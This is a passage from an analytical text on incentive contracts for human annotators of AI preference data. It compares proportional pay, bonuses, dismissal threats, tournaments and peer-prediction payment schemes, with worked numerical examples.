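The losses can be compared only within a column, because the omitted constants differ between the contracts. Checking four times as many items cuts the loss to 25% of its original level under proportional pay and to about 44% under a bonus. A buyer who checks 100 items would need to check 200 to halve the loss under proportional pay and about 320 under a bonus.

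Better checks also reduce the loss more under proportional pay. Doubling the Fisher information halves the loss under a proportional contract but reduces it by only 29% under a bonus.

The constants can be worked out for the running example, with c = 0.48 and both contracts aimed at η = 0.944:

| | 100 checked items | 400 checked items |
|---|---|---|
| Extra average pay, proportional contract | $2.81 | $0.71 |
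| Extra average pay, bonus contract | $5.30 | $1.93 |
| Pass mark for the bonus | 69 | 279 |
| Chance of missing the bonus despite working at the target | 18% | 9% |

The proportional contract is cheaper in both columns, and its relative advantage grows with n, from a factor of 1.9 to 2.7. Liu and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with these functions and in checks based on four public preference datasets.

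But all of these losses are small next to the $303 the buyer would keep with perfect observation. Going from 100 to 400 checks saves $3.37 under the bonus contract and $2.10 under the proportional one, so the extra 300 checks are worthwhile only if they cost at most about a cent each. If a check costs a dollar, the buyer using proportional pay does best with about 17 checks, spending about $17 on them and about $16 on compensating the annotator for risk. The amounts scale roughly with the annotator's dislike of risk, and someone who needs this week's pay for this week's rent may dislike it far more than the example assumes. Someone who labels many batches can offset bad weeks with good ones. Unless annotators are much more risk-averse than in the example, the choice between the two contracts matters less than having a usable check at all.

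### When effort comes in a few fixed levels

Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2023), in *Monitoring with Rich Data*, found the opposite ranking. Their agent is also risk-averse and their principal also sees n noisy signals, but the agent chooses from a finite set of actions. The loss under the best bonus contract then falls exponentially with n, and no other contract has a faster exponential rate. The loss under proportional pay still falls no faster than 1/n.

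The difference is already large with few signals. In one of their examples, an agent either works or doesn't, and each signal is normally distributed with variance 1 and a mean of 1 if the agent works and 0 otherwise. The first-best wage is 16.1. With 10 signals, their formulas give an extra cost of 1.30 for the best proportional contract and at most 0.58 for the best bonus contract. With 20 signals, the figures are 0.65 and at most 0.004.

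The bonus works this well only if the pass mark is very lenient. Frick and colleagues show that it should sit just above the result expected from the lower effort level, far below what a hard-working agent normally achieves. An agent who works may still fail through bad luck, which makes pay random, so the buyer has to compensate the agent for that risk. An agent who doesn't work may pass through good luck, but this only weakens the incentive, and a slightly larger bonus makes up for it. As signals accumulate, avoiding the unlucky failures matters more and more, so the mark should be as low as the incentive allows.

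The speed of convergence depends on how easy it is to tell the target action from the lower-effort action that most resembles it. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures this difference. It is zero when two actions produce the same distribution of signals and grows as the distributions become more different. If the smallest divergence between the target action and any lower-effort action is D, the loss falls roughly as e^(−Dn).

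Continuous effort breaks this argument because the annotator can always work slightly below the target. A shortfall of r changes the distribution of passes by a divergence of about Ir²/2, which goes to zero with r. The smallest divergence is therefore zero, and no exponential rate is left. The buyer now has to detect small departures from the target, rather than tell apart a few well-separated actions as with fixed levels, and the information for detecting them grows only in proportion to n.

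In the running example, suppose the annotator can choose only η = 0 or η = 0.944, and the buyer sets a lenient mark of 220 out of 400, with a bonus worth 0.165 in utility. An annotator who clicks at random averages 200 passes and gets the bonus less than 3% of the time, while one who works at the target averages 291 and almost never misses it. So the annotator works at the target, and the buyer pays almost exactly the first-best wage. But if the annotator can choose any η, their best choice is about 0.38, which still earns the bonus 96% of the time with a small fraction of the effort.

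Liu and colleagues also consider a compromise in which effort lies on a grid with steps of size r. The best effort level may be up to half a step from the nearest grid point, which reduces the buyer's payoff by an amount of order r², while the loss from hidden effort falls as e^(−r²n), up to a constant in the exponent. With the best r for a given n, the total loss is of order log n / n. This would be much smaller than the loss under the bonus with continuous effort, but the buyer cannot confine an annotator to a grid.

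Continuous effort seems to describe labelling better than fixed levels do. An annotator may only be able to read an item or guess, but they can read any share of a batch, so η can take 1,001 values in a batch of 1,000 labels. The case for fixed levels is stronger when careful work takes a lot of upfront effort however many items they label, such as studying long guidelines or installing a program needed to test code. After that, an annotator may find it natural to do the whole batch properly. If this makes intermediate levels unattractive, a lenient bonus may work nearly as well as Frick and colleagues predict.

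Evidence on actual bonuses doesn't settle the matter. Frick and colleagues cite a survey of firms that use bonus contracts, in which the most common answer was that 75 to 100% of workers receive the bonus. They read this as support for lenient marks. But in the continuous model workers settle above the mark, so they usually get the bonus too. In the running example, they get it 82% of the time with 100 checks and 91% with 400.

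### Tests that use more than a count

Counting passes gives every checked item the same weight, which suits the coin-flip model. In the temperature model, how much a wrong answer reveals about effort depends on the size of the score difference.

In their paper on golden questions, Liu and colleagues therefore replace the count with a maximum-likelihood estimate, the value of η that makes the annotator's observed answers most probable. The buyer pays the bonus if the estimate passes a test. The paper covers both effort models and a case in which annotators write the answers themselves and the quality of the writing is normally distributed around their level of effort. The loss under a bonus contract is again of order 1/√(n log n).

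In ordinary hypothesis testing, by contrast, the chance of confusing two given levels of effort falls exponentially as the sample grows. The bonus has a slower rate because an annotator, unlike a fixed quantity, reacts to the test, and a more precise test lets them set their effort closer to the threshold. A better statistical method can therefore improve the constant, but it doesn't change the slow rate as long as effort is continuous.

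### The assumptions that carry the result

Risk aversion and limits on pay are both essential. Without risk aversion, one check is enough. Without limits on pay, a principal may get almost the first-best outcome from a single noisy signal, as Mirrlees showed in an older result that Frick and colleagues discuss. The principal attaches a catastrophic penalty to results so bad that a diligent agent almost never produces them. Both papers rule this out by assuming a lower bound on wages, though the bound may be far below zero.

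The contracts in the running example use that freedom. Under the bonus contract with 100 checks, an annotator who fails owes the buyer $37. Under the proportional contract with 17 checks, an annotator working exactly at the target would owe money about one time in six. No platform could collect such debts, so pay needs a floor, which changes the problem.

The models also assume that the annotator chooses η once and learns the result afterwards. If the interface shows a running score, a bonus contract gives the annotator no reason to read carefully after reaching the pass mark or falling too far behind to reach it. Proportional pay maintains the incentive throughout. It is also easier to understand, because the annotator only needs to know how much each passed item pays. To respond to a bonus as the theory predicts, the annotator has to know the pass mark, the number of checked items, and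 roughly how care changes the odds of reaching the mark.

The models also assume that the buyer counts the passes honestly. If one item decides whether the annotator earns the whole bonus, the buyer has a strong reason to find fault with that item. Under a proportional contract, each dispute is over the price of only a single pass.

The most demanding assumption is that the buyer knows the annotator's costs. The slope of the proportional contract depends on E′(η*), and the size of the bonus depends on E(η*). The buyer cannot measure either directly, and both surely differ between annotators. Dütting and colleagues note more generally that optimal contracts need exact knowledge of costs and probabilities and can be sensitive to small errors in them.

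The bonus contract is more sensitive to such errors than the proportional contract. Suppose careful work costs an annotator a third more than the buyer assumed, but the base pay is high enough for them to accept either contract. Under the proportional contract with 400 checks, this annotator lowers η from 0.94 to about 0.75. Under the bonus contract, the bonus is worth 0.177 on average at the target level while the effort costs 0.214, and no lower level of care is worthwhile either, so the annotator takes the base pay and labels at random. The same would happen if careful work cost just over a tenth more than assumed. A larger bonus gives the buyer some margin for error, but it makes pay more random, so the buyer must compensate the annotator for more risk.

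A theorem by Gabriel Carroll, which Dütting and colleagues review, also supports proportional pay. It assumes that the principal knows some of the actions available to the agent, suspects there are others, and wants the contract with the best worst-case payoff. Under broad assumptions, that contract pays the agent a fixed share of the value produced, because the agent then never gains from an unforeseen action unless the principal gains too. The result applies only partly to labelling, because the buyer pays for passed checks rather than value. An annotator who finds a way to pass checks without reading the answers, such as guessing what the supervisor likes, earns more under proportional pay while the labels get worse.

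## When pay cannot go below zero and the penalty is losing the work

Most of the contracts worked out so far sometimes require the annotator to pay the buyer. Limited liability rules this out by setting a floor on pay, usually zero. Dütting and colleagues include this floor in their basic model, partly because it excludes trivial but unrealistic solutions such as selling the project to the agent. With the floor, an annotator cannot lose money by guessing, so the buyer can encourage care only by paying more for good results or by threatening to stop offering work.

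### The two contracts with a floor at zero

This example is a new calculation that does not appear in the papers. The annotator is risk-neutral and has an outside option worth nothing. The labels are worth ½η^(4/5), effort η costs 0.25η², and the buyer checks 100 items. The signal strength is c = 0.98, which Liu and colleagues use in simulations of self-consistency checks, where the buyer gives an annotator the same pair twice and compares the two labels. At this value, a careful annotator contradicts their first label 1% of the time. One unit is again $1,000.

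In the first-best case, the buyer raises care until 0.4η^(−0.2) = 0.5η, which gives η = 0.83. The labels are then worth $431, the effort costs $172, and the buyer keeps $259.

A proportional contract needs a slope of 2E′(η)/c = 0.847, or $8.47 per pass, to reach this level. A careful annotator passes about 91 items and earns $768. To bring average pay down to $172, the buyer would have to set the base at −$596, which is impossible under the zero floor on pay.

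With a base of zero, an annotator facing slope β chooses η = βc, and average pay is

β(1 + cη)/2 = η/(2c) + η²/2

The first term is the payment for the 50 items that a guesser would pass anyway. It makes care so expensive that the buyer's best choice is to settle for η = 0.11.

| Contract | Care, η | Average pay | Cost of effort | Buyer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional, base −$596 | 0.83 | $172 | $172 | $259 |
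| Proportional, same slope, base zero | 0.83 | $768 | $172 | −$337 |
| Best proportional, base zero | 0.11 | $63 | $3 | $23 |
| Bonus of $190 for 87 or more passes, base zero | 0.84 | $179 | $176 | $256 |

The bonus contract recovers almost the whole first-best payoff. Its success depends on the annotator having no better choice anywhere between guessing and full care. Exact binomial probabilities give these results:

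| Care, η | Chance of the bonus | Annotator's average gain after effort |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | practically 0% | $0 |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | −$62 |
| 0.7 | 28% | −$69 |
| 0.8 | 81% | −$6 |
| 0.84 | 94% | $3 |
| 0.9 | 99.8% | −$13 |
| 1 | 100% | −$60 |

The annotator's best choice is η = 0.84, but guessing is only $3 worse. If the bonus were below about $187, guessing would be better.

### Why the ranking reverses

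The proportional contract did better in the previous section because it made pay less random, but a risk-neutral annotator doesn't mind randomness. The buyer now loses by paying rent, which is pay beyond what the annotator needs to cover effort and the outside option, and by accepting less care to avoid paying rent. At $8.47 per pass, an annotator who guesses on every item earns $424. The bonus pays a guesser almost nothing, since the chance of guessing 87 items out of 100 correctly is less than one in 100 trillion.

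Pay that rises steadily above a threshold can have the same effect as a bonus at a pass mark, because in both cases the buyer doesn't pay for results that guessing would produce. Suppose the buyer pays nothing for the first 70 passes and $8.47 for each one after that. The annotator again chooses η = 0.83, earns $175 on average, and leaves the buyer with $256. The standard deviation of pay is about $25, compared with $45 under the bonus, so a risk-averse annotator would probably prefer this contract.

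Even paying the annotator a share of the labels' true value would leave the buyer better off than paying per passed check. If the buyer could measure that value, the best share to offer would be 40%. The annotator would then choose η = 0.39, and the buyer would keep $140, compared with $23 under the best contract that pays per passed check.

The number of checks now matters even without risk aversion. With one checked item, the bonus and the proportional contract are identical, and the buyer keeps $23. A bonus for passing two out of two checks raises this to $99, and one for passing three out of three raises it to $176. With ten checks, a bonus of $277 for a perfect score leads the annotator to read everything, and the buyer keeps about $249. Requiring a perfect score works because careful annotators fail a check only 1% of the time.

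The mark can also be too high. Dütting and colleagues explain that when the agent has only two actions, the best contract pays only for the outcome whose probability rises by the largest factor when the agent works. If the annotator in the example could only guess or choose η = 0.83, the contract would pay only for 100 passes out of 100. An annotator at η = 0.83 passes all 100 about once in 17,600 batches, so the prize would have to be $3 million. But an annotator who can choose any level of care would read everything, win the prize 37% of the time and collect $1.1 million on average.

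In *Delegated Classification*, Saig, Talgam-Cohen and Rosenfeld (2023) derive threshold contracts for a related problem, in which a firm pays a contractor to train a classifier and judges the result by its accuracy. The contractor's effort is the amount of data collected rather than the care taken over each label. When the learning task is reasonably well-behaved, the contract pays only if accuracy reaches a threshold. They leave open whether such a simple contract is also robust when the buyer lacks full information.

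In the labelling example, the $190 bonus stops motivating careful work if that work costs the annotator just 2% more than the buyer assumed, so it is even more sensitive to misjudged costs than the bonus for the risk-averse annotator. A $250 bonus would still motivate someone whose costs are a third higher, but an annotator with the assumed costs would then receive about $60 in rent, and the buyer would keep $199. When costs differ between annotators and the buyer can't tell whose are higher, the buyer has to leave some annotators rent to keep most of them careful.

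A fixed mark also makes annotators bear the risk of a hard batch. Suppose the pairs are closer than usual and c drops from 0.98 to 0.90. An annotator at η = 0.84 would now get the bonus 66% of the time, and the average payout of $126 would no longer cover the $176 of effort.

### Competing for a fixed number of bonuses

The buyer can protect annotators from hard batches by comparing annotators with each other. In a tournament, pay depends on rank. Lazear and Rosen (1981) showed in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* that rank-based pay can be as efficient as pay based on individual output when workers are risk-neutral.

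*High-Effort Crowds* (Zhang and Schoenebeck, 2023) applies tournaments to crowd work in which pay cannot be negative and effort is continuous. It starts with an example of why paying workers in proportion to their scores can be expensive. Full effort costs a worker $10 and earns an average score of 10, while 90% effort costs $9 and earns 9.9. To make the last tenth of effort worthwhile, the buyer has to pay $10 per point. If pay could be negative, the buyer could subtract 9 points from everyone's score and pay $10 on average. With non-negative pay and scores that can be as low as zero, the buyer cannot subtract those points, and average pay is $100.

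The best prize structure for a contest depends on whether the prize needed to motivate effort more than covers everyone's costs. If it does, risk-neutral workers should compete for one top prize. If it doesn't, the buyer has to pay more people. A single $80 prize, for example, might motivate ten workers to put in $10 of effort each, but they would lose $2 each on average, so they would refuse to take part. Raising the prize alone would change how hard they work. One solution is to pay everyone above a certain rank the same amount.

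In the labelling example with a large group of annotators and bell-shaped scores, this solution pays about $182 to each of the top 95% and nothing to the rest. This is close to the $190 bonus, which 94% of annotators receive. The prize structure changes when annotators dislike risk, because each extra dollar in a top prize then motivates them less than the one before. Zhang and Schoenebeck find that prizes should still go only to people above some rank, with larger prizes for higher ranks.

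Unlike the fixed mark, rank-based pay with a prize for the top 95% also supports a second, low-effort equilibrium, in which everyone chooses η of about 0.5. Nobody gains by working harder, because 95% already get the prize, or by slacking further. Average pay is the same as in the first equilibrium, for about a third of the effort. *Tournaments with a Standard* (Drugov, Ryvkin and Zhang, 2024) studies tournaments in which a prize also requires a minimum performance. A minimum of 87 passes would remove the low-effort equilibrium here, though it would bring back the risk of a hard batch.

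Tournaments can also reward dishonest labels. An annotator competing for a single top prize may gain from reporting in a way that makes their score more variable, even if it lowers their average. Zhang and Schoenebeck suggest adding random noise to everyone's score, so that extra variability gives less of an advantage. In many of their simulations, noise with five times the standard deviation of the original scores was enough. But noise also makes scores reflect effort less clearly, so the buyer may have to pay more for the same effort.

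### The wage that makes dismissal a threat

Many buyers pay a flat rate and stop giving work to annotators whose labels look bad. Let w be the pay for a batch, e the cost of labelling it carefully, and q the chance that the buyer catches an annotator who guesses. An annotator who is caught keeps the pay for that batch but gets no more work. The continuation factor ρ is the chance that another batch will follow, reduced slightly if the annotator is impatient. The annotator's outside option is worth nothing.

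An annotator who always works carefully has a job worth

V = w − e + ρV, so V = (w − e)/(1 − ρ)

Guessing on one batch saves e but puts the rest of the job at risk. Careful work is the better choice if

w − e + ρV ≥ w + (1 − q)ρV, or qρV ≥ e

Substituting for V gives the no-shirking wage:

w ≥ e(1 + (1 − ρ)/(qρ))

Pay has to exceed the cost of effort, e, because an annotator who earns only e loses nothing when the work stops. The excess, called rent, provides the incentive. With e = 1 and q = 0.1, the wage is about 2.1 if ρ = 0.9 and 11 if ρ = 0.5. Catching every guesser (q = 1) would lower it to 1.1 and 2, respectively. If a dismissed annotator could earn a surplus on another platform, the wage would have to rise by the same amount per batch.

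Short contracts weaken the threat further. In a typical six-week contract of the kind Lambert describes, with weekly batches and no chance of renewal, a wage of 2.1 doesn't motivate care even in the first week. Guessing through the remaining five weeks would earn about 8.6, so a 10% chance of losing them is an expected loss of 0.86, less than the effort saved. A data company that can move good annotators between clients could raise ρ and so motivate the same care at a lower wage.

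### When careful annotators lose their work too

Suppose the buyer also dismisses a careful annotator after a share f of batches. This makes the job worth less and narrows the difference in risk between careful work and guessing. The condition becomes

w ≥ e[1 + (1 − ρ(1 − f))/(ρ(q − f))]

With q = 0.1 and f = 0.05, the required wage doubles, from 2.1 to 4.2 at ρ = 0.9 and from 11 to 22 at ρ = 0.5. It grows without limit as f approaches q.

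Both q and f depend on where the buyer sets the mark. Suppose the supervisor from the earlier example, who agrees with a fully careful annotator on 74% of pairs and with a guesser on 50%, checks 20 pairs per batch. The usual formula accounts only for the temptation to guess on everything. An annotator can also skip a few items, so the last two columns of this table give the wage needed for full care when effort is continuous and costs eη².

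| Minimum agreements to keep the job | Guessers dismissed | Careful annotators dismissed | Wage to prevent pure guessing, ρ = 0.9 | Wage for full care, ρ = 0.9 | Wage for full care, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 of 20 | 59% | 1.8% | 1.2 | 3.2 | 18 |
| 13 of 20 | 87% | 12% | 1.3 | 1.9 | 5.3 |

The lenient mark hardly raises the risk of dismissal for an annotator who skips one item in ten. The stricter mark makes dismissal for such small lapses more likely, so it needs a much lower wage to secure full care, even though roughly one careful annotator in eight loses the work under it after each batch. The lenient mark looks slightly cheaper if guessing is the only alternative to careful work. The calculation leaves out the cost of recruiting and training replacements, which would favour the lenient mark.

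False dismissals affect some annotators more than others. The careful annotator from a different group, who agrees with this supervisor on 62% of pairs, would have a 19% chance of losing the job after a batch under the lenient mark and a 51% chance under the strict one. An annotator who reads everything but lacks expertise could fare just as badly. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) raises a related concern that schemes that reward effort may disadvantage people with little time, few resources or less familiarity with the task.

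### Rejecting bad work

The buyer can make the threat stronger by refusing to pay for the batch in which it catches the annotator. With no false rejections, the required wage falls to

w ≥ ρe + e(1 − ρ)/q

At q = 0.1, this wage is 1.9 for ρ = 0.9 and 5.5 for ρ = 0.5. The second figure is half the wage that dismissal alone requires. Rejection works even if the annotator expects no further batches, but the wage is then e/q, or 10 at q = 0.1. If the buyer catches all careless work, a wage of e is enough and the annotator earns no rent.

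That last case is close to the view of Horton and Chilton (2010) in *The Labor Economics of Paid Crowdsourcing*. They accept that hidden effort creates a principal-agent problem but consider it fairly easy to solve in most crowd work. They argue that buyers can make shirking a dominated strategy, one that is worse for the worker whatever else happens, by rejecting poor work or not rehiring the people who produce it. The remaining problem is to attract enough workers.

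Their argument requires output to be observable and closely related to effort. Both conditions held in their experiments on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, where workers clicked back and forth between two bars on a screen and the software recorded every miss. Preference labels that the buyer can check by running code come close to meeting both conditions.

For most preference labels, rejecting work has the same problems as the contracts above. Refusing to pay for any label that fails a check is a proportional contract with a base of zero, so guessers still get paid for half their labels. If the check is agreement with the supervisor described above, careful reading raises the chance of payment for an item by only 24 percentage points. The rate per item must therefore be at least 4.2 times the cost of reading it, and the careful annotator still goes unpaid for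 26% of the items. Refusing to pay for a whole batch that scores below a pass mark works like the bonus contract. It can be much cheaper, but it needs enough checks and a well-chosen pass mark.

Buyers also have to be honest about which work they reject. On Mechanical Turk, the buyer alone decides whether to approve a submission, and the worker gets nothing if the buyer rejects it. A buyer can save money in the short run by rejecting good work, but annotators have no reason to be careful if they expect careful and careless batches to be rejected equally often.

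Horton and Chilton acknowledge in a footnote that their solution can fail when buyers do not know "what right looks like" and when combining other workers' answers doesn't help to determine quality. The first condition is true of many preference labels, so the buyer may have to rely on other annotators' labels for the same pairs.

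## Paying annotators for agreement with one another

When two annotators label the same pair, the buyer can compare their labels even if nobody knows which answer is better. Peer prediction is the general name for pay based on such comparisons. It turns effort into a game, because the check on one annotator, Ana, is now the label of another, Ben, who also chooses how carefully to read. The chance that they match is

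(1 + cη₁η₂)/2

where η₁ and η₂ are their commitment rates and c is the signal strength, with Ben in the supervisor's place. If Ben flips coins, η₂ is zero and Ana's matches are pure luck, so she gains nothing by reading. The model's prediction is therefore an equilibrium, a set of choices from which nobody gains by changing only their own. These games usually have several.

### Why plain agreement pays people not to read

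Suppose 80% of careful people prefer one answer in each pair, and this answer is equally likely to appear first or second. Reading a pair takes an annotator 10 cents' worth of effort, and the buyer pays a dollar for every match.

If Ana and Ben both read, they match 68% of the time and each gains 58 cents per item after effort. Neither wants to be the only one to stop reading, since the match rate would drop to 50%. If both always choose the first answer, they match every time, do no work and gain a dollar per item. Neither wants to be the only one to start reading, because that would cut their gain to 40 cents. Both outcomes are therefore equilibria, but annotators gain far more from the one that produces worthless labels.

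This kind of outcome is an uninformed equilibrium, meaning that it is stable and the labels don't depend on what the answers contain. The buyer could defeat this particular rule by showing the two answers in a different order to each annotator, but both annotators could still choose the longer answer.

### Subtracting the agreement that needs no reading

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, use labels on other items to estimate how often two annotators would agree without reading. The buyer pays for a match on the shared item and subtracts this estimate. Liu and Chen (2017), in *Sequential Peer Prediction*, write the payment as

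B × [match − f₁f₂ − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)]

Here "match" is 1 if the two labels agree and 0 otherwise, and B is the size of the bonus. f₁ and f₂ are the shares of other items on which each annotator chose the first answer, measured on a separate set for each annotator. If Ana chose it on 6 of 10 items and Ben on 7 of a different 10, the subtracted term is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54. With B = $1, a match earns Ana 46 cents and a mismatch costs her 54 cents. The two sets must not overlap, or the subtraction would also remove agreement that comes from reading the same answers.

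| What the two annotators do | Match rate | Net gain under plain agreement | Net gain after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both read | 68% | 58¢ | 8¢ |
| Both always choose the first answer | 100% | 100¢ | 0¢ |
| Both flip coins | 50% | 50¢ | 0¢ |
| Ana reads, Ben always chooses the first | 50% | Ana 40¢, Ben 50¢ | Ana −10¢, Ben 0¢ |

Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that full effort with truthful labels is an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium pays anyone more. This holds even when annotators differ in ability, randomise, or treat each item differently. Their model assumes that every item has a correct answer, which nobody can look up, and that an annotator who makes no effort does no better than chance.

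The uninformed equilibria still exist, but they now pay nothing. In the example, reading raises Ana's average bonus by 18 cents times the share of items Ben reads, so it covers her effort only if she expects that share to be at least 56%. An annotator who believes that colleagues mostly click through without reading therefore has no reason to read either.

If reading the answers takes effort, no pay rule based only on annotators' labels can rule out stable outcomes in which nobody reads them. When everyone else labels without reading, reading does not help an annotator predict their labels, so she can find the best-paid label without it. A standard existence theorem for games guarantees that at least one set of such blind strategies is stable.

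Dasgupta and Ghosh show that careful, truthful labelling becomes essentially the only equilibrium if each item has some chance of being labelled by a trusted annotator, who reports honestly and is right more often than a coin flip. The buyer doesn't need to know who the trusted annotators are. The chance can be very small in their theorem, but the bonus may then have to be large. If 5% of Ana's comparisons are with a trusted annotator and everyone else clicks blindly, the bonus in the example has to exceed $11 before reading pays. Once everyone reads, that bonus costs the buyer about $2 per label for 10 cents of effort.

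The subtraction also makes some payments negative, which limited liability forbids. Adding a dollar per item would prevent this, but a coin-flipper would then earn $1.00 and a careful annotator $1.18. Setting a pass mark for the total score or running a tournament avoids paying so much for guesses.

### How large the bonus should be

Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment rule doesn't specify B, and a buyer who doesn't know how much effort annotators need to put in can't calculate it. Liu and Chen propose learning it by posting a bonus, observing the labels and adjusting the bonus. In their model, the effort needed for each item is drawn at random, and the annotator sees it before deciding whether to read the item. The annotator reads every item that needs less than some threshold of effort and skims the rest. The commitment rate is the share of items below that threshold.

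Write p_H for the accuracy of reading, p_L for that of skimming, and p̄ for the average accuracy of the group. When the correct answer is equally often first and second, reading an item is worthwhile if its cost is below

B × (p_H − p_L) × (2p̄ − 1)

The last factor depends on how careful everyone else is. Suppose reading is 80% accurate and skimming 60%, and the extra cost of reading an item is spread evenly between 0 and 20 cents. Annotators then read 12.5% of items with a $0.50 bonus, a third with a $1 bonus, and three-quarters with a $1.50 bonus. A higher bonus makes everyone more careful, which makes each comparison more informative and gives everyone a further reason to read.

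Liu and Chen prove that this equilibrium is the only one with a positive threshold when skimming beats chance and the distribution of costs meets a regularity condition. There are still equilibria in which all annotators choose the same answer or all reverse their labels. Reversing labels pays as much as reporting them honestly, but the uninformed equilibria pay less.

To judge a bonus, the buyer needs to know how accurate the labels are. Liu and Chen infer this from the match rate m, because two annotators match either when both are right or when both are wrong:

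m = p̄² + (1 − p̄)², so p̄ = ½ + ½√(2m − 1)

A match rate of 68% implies an accuracy of 80%, assuming that annotators make mistakes independently. If they all choose the longer answer, they match every time and the buyer infers perfect accuracy.

Annotators who expect to come back may also slack off deliberately to convince the buyer that careful work requires a higher bonus. Liu and Chen therefore split the group at random and use a form of cross-validation, in which annotators' own labels don't set their future bonuses. They show that the total loss from posting wrong bonuses over T rounds grows no faster than about T^(3/4). This guarantee is weak for short projects, such as a six-week contract with weekly deliveries, which has only six rounds. The bound on the average loss per round falls as T^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds.

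### Three answers and three annotators

The subtraction treats items as interchangeable draws from the same source. Comparisons are not interchangeable, because someone who prefers A to B and B to C will probably prefer A to C. Chen, Feng and Yu (2024) base a payment on this link in *Carrot and Stick*.

Take three answers to the same prompt. Ana compares A with B, Ben compares C with B, and Chloe compares C with A. Each label s is +1 if the annotator prefers the answer named first, and −1 otherwise. Ana's bonus-penalty payment is

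s_Ana × s_Ben − s_Ana × s_Chloe

She gains when her label matches Ben's and loses when it matches Chloe's. If she prefers A to B, then A is probably good and B is probably bad. She should therefore expect C to do better against B than against A, which makes Ben more likely than Chloe to report +1.

The payment takes three values. Ana gets +2 if the other two labels place C between A and B in the order she reported. She gets −2 if the three labels form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. In every other case she gets zero. A buyer who wants to avoid negative pay has to add 2 to each payment. (Chen and colleagues suggest adding 1, but that leaves a worst case of −1.)

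The argument depends on strong stochastic transitivity, which means that if most people prefer A to B and most prefer B to C, then the majority for A over C must be larger than either of those majorities. The Bradley-Terry model has this property. With three answers spaced one point apart, 73% of people prefer the better of two neighbours and 88% prefer the best to the worst. Suppose Ana knows the spacing but not the order. After preferring A to B, she should expect a careful reader to prefer C to B 58% of the time and C to A 42% of the time. She then earns 0.33 on average if she labels honestly, −0.33 if she reverses her labels, and zero if she flips a coin.

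Chen and colleagues prove that honesty is a strict equilibrium, meaning that any deviation lowers an annotator's expected pay if the others are honest. They then consider every symmetric equilibrium, in which all annotators use the same strategy. If the strategy ignores the answers, Ben's and Chloe's labels have the same distribution and the two terms cancel, so everyone earns zero on average. An annotator who sometimes randomises after seeing a preference must be indifferent between the two labels, which is possible only if the strategy ignores the answers. That leaves honesty and universal reversal, which pay the same positive amount. The theorem doesn't rule out better-paid equilibria in which annotators use different strategies, though these would take elaborate coordination.

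They also show that any other payment that works under all the same conditions must be a positive multiple of the bonus-penalty payment plus an amount that Ana's own label cannot affect.

The scheme needs at least three answers per prompt and labels on the linked pairs, so a buyer who wanted only one comparison has to pay for more. The payment is also noisy. In the Bradley-Terry example, its standard deviation is 1.25, against a mean of 0.33. An honest annotator needs about 60 labels for their expected average payment to be two standard deviations above zero, compared with about 30 if the buyer pays for matches on the same pair. Chen and colleagues suggest averaging over several pairs of peers to reduce the noise.

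Chen and colleagues leave effort out of their model. They assume that annotators already know their preferences and decide only whether to report them. They expect that the scheme could cover a choice between working and not working, but think that finer levels of effort would need further assumptions.

They tested the payment on two existing datasets, the first of which contains rankings of ten kinds of sushi. To limit differences in taste, they selected 249 women aged 30 to 49 who had mostly grown up in the same regions of Japan and had spent more than five minutes on their rankings. More than 75% of these women would have earned a positive average payment across 100 random draws, compared with about half when random labels replaced everyone's answers. The second dataset records the favourite artists of 1,892 users of the music site Last.fm. The payment rewarded users for agreeing with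 a friend more than with a stranger about whether they listened to Lady Gaga. The average payment was 0.37 with real data and close to zero with random reports.

Nobody in either dataset received these payments or chose how much effort to make in response to them, so the tests do not show that people would read more carefully to earn them. They do show that real tastes have roughly the structure the payments require. In the sushi data, however, up to a quarter of people who reported their real tastes would have received a zero or negative payment, even in a group selected for similar preferences.

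### Rankings and shuffled answers

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, return to rewarding plain agreement, but between rankings. Each annotator ranks a set of answers, earning one point for each pair that a peer orders the same way and losing one for each pair the peer orders differently. Four answers make six pairs, so an annotator who differs from the peer on one pair scores 5 − 1 = 4.

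The main condition is that every annotator is more likely to perceive two answers in the right order than with their positions swapped, whatever that annotator thinks of the other answers. Another condition is that no answer looks better than another before anyone reads them. Annotators can differ in accuracy, which the bonus-penalty model doesn't allow.

Under these conditions, if the peers are honest, an honest ranking gives an annotator at least as good a chance of reaching any given score as any other ranking. The proof corrects a dishonest ranking one pair of neighbouring answers at a time, and each correction improves the whole distribution of scores. The result is stronger than a guarantee about average pay because it also covers annotators who are risk-averse or who only need to reach a pass mark or keep their jobs. When annotators rank different subsets of answers, the guarantee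 requires scoring each annotator against one randomly chosen peer, because adding up scores from several peers can invalidate it.

If all annotators submit the same fixed ranking, they all get the maximum score. *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* proposes shuffling the answers, and possibly rephrasing them, separately for each annotator. Always choosing the first answer then produces no more agreement than chance. Among strategies that don't depend on how the interface orders or words the answers, honest ranking pays the most, tied only with everyone reversing their honest rankings.

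In simulations with 25 annotators and 30 items, honest rankings produced better score distributions than random ones, as the theorem predicts. The score was also more sensitive to a drop in one annotator's accuracy than the six alternatives were. With real sushi rankings, honest reports still earned more on average, but their advantage no longer held at every score.

Shuffling doesn't help when annotators can coordinate on something visible in the answers themselves. *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* names such "cheap signals" as a limitation, with the example of reviewers who rank papers by the authors' institutions. For preference labels, the obvious candidate is length. If everyone picks the longer answer, and length is unrelated to both quality and position, every scheme in this section pays more for the shortcut than for reading:

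| Average payment before effort | Everyone reads | Everyone picks the longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| Match minus chance agreement, $1 bonus, 80–20 pairs | $0.18 | $0.50 |
| Bonus-penalty, Bradley-Terry example | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Ranking agreement, as a share of the maximum | below 100% | 100% |

The theorems assume that annotators see nothing they could coordinate on except their own judgements of quality, so these figures don't contradict them. A buyer who suspects the length rule can record each choice as "longer" or "shorter" before applying Dasgupta and Ghosh's subtraction. Everyone following the rule would then appear to give the same answer to every item and the payment would fall to zero, but this works only for shortcuts the buyer has thought of.

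### A model with effort and truthfulness together

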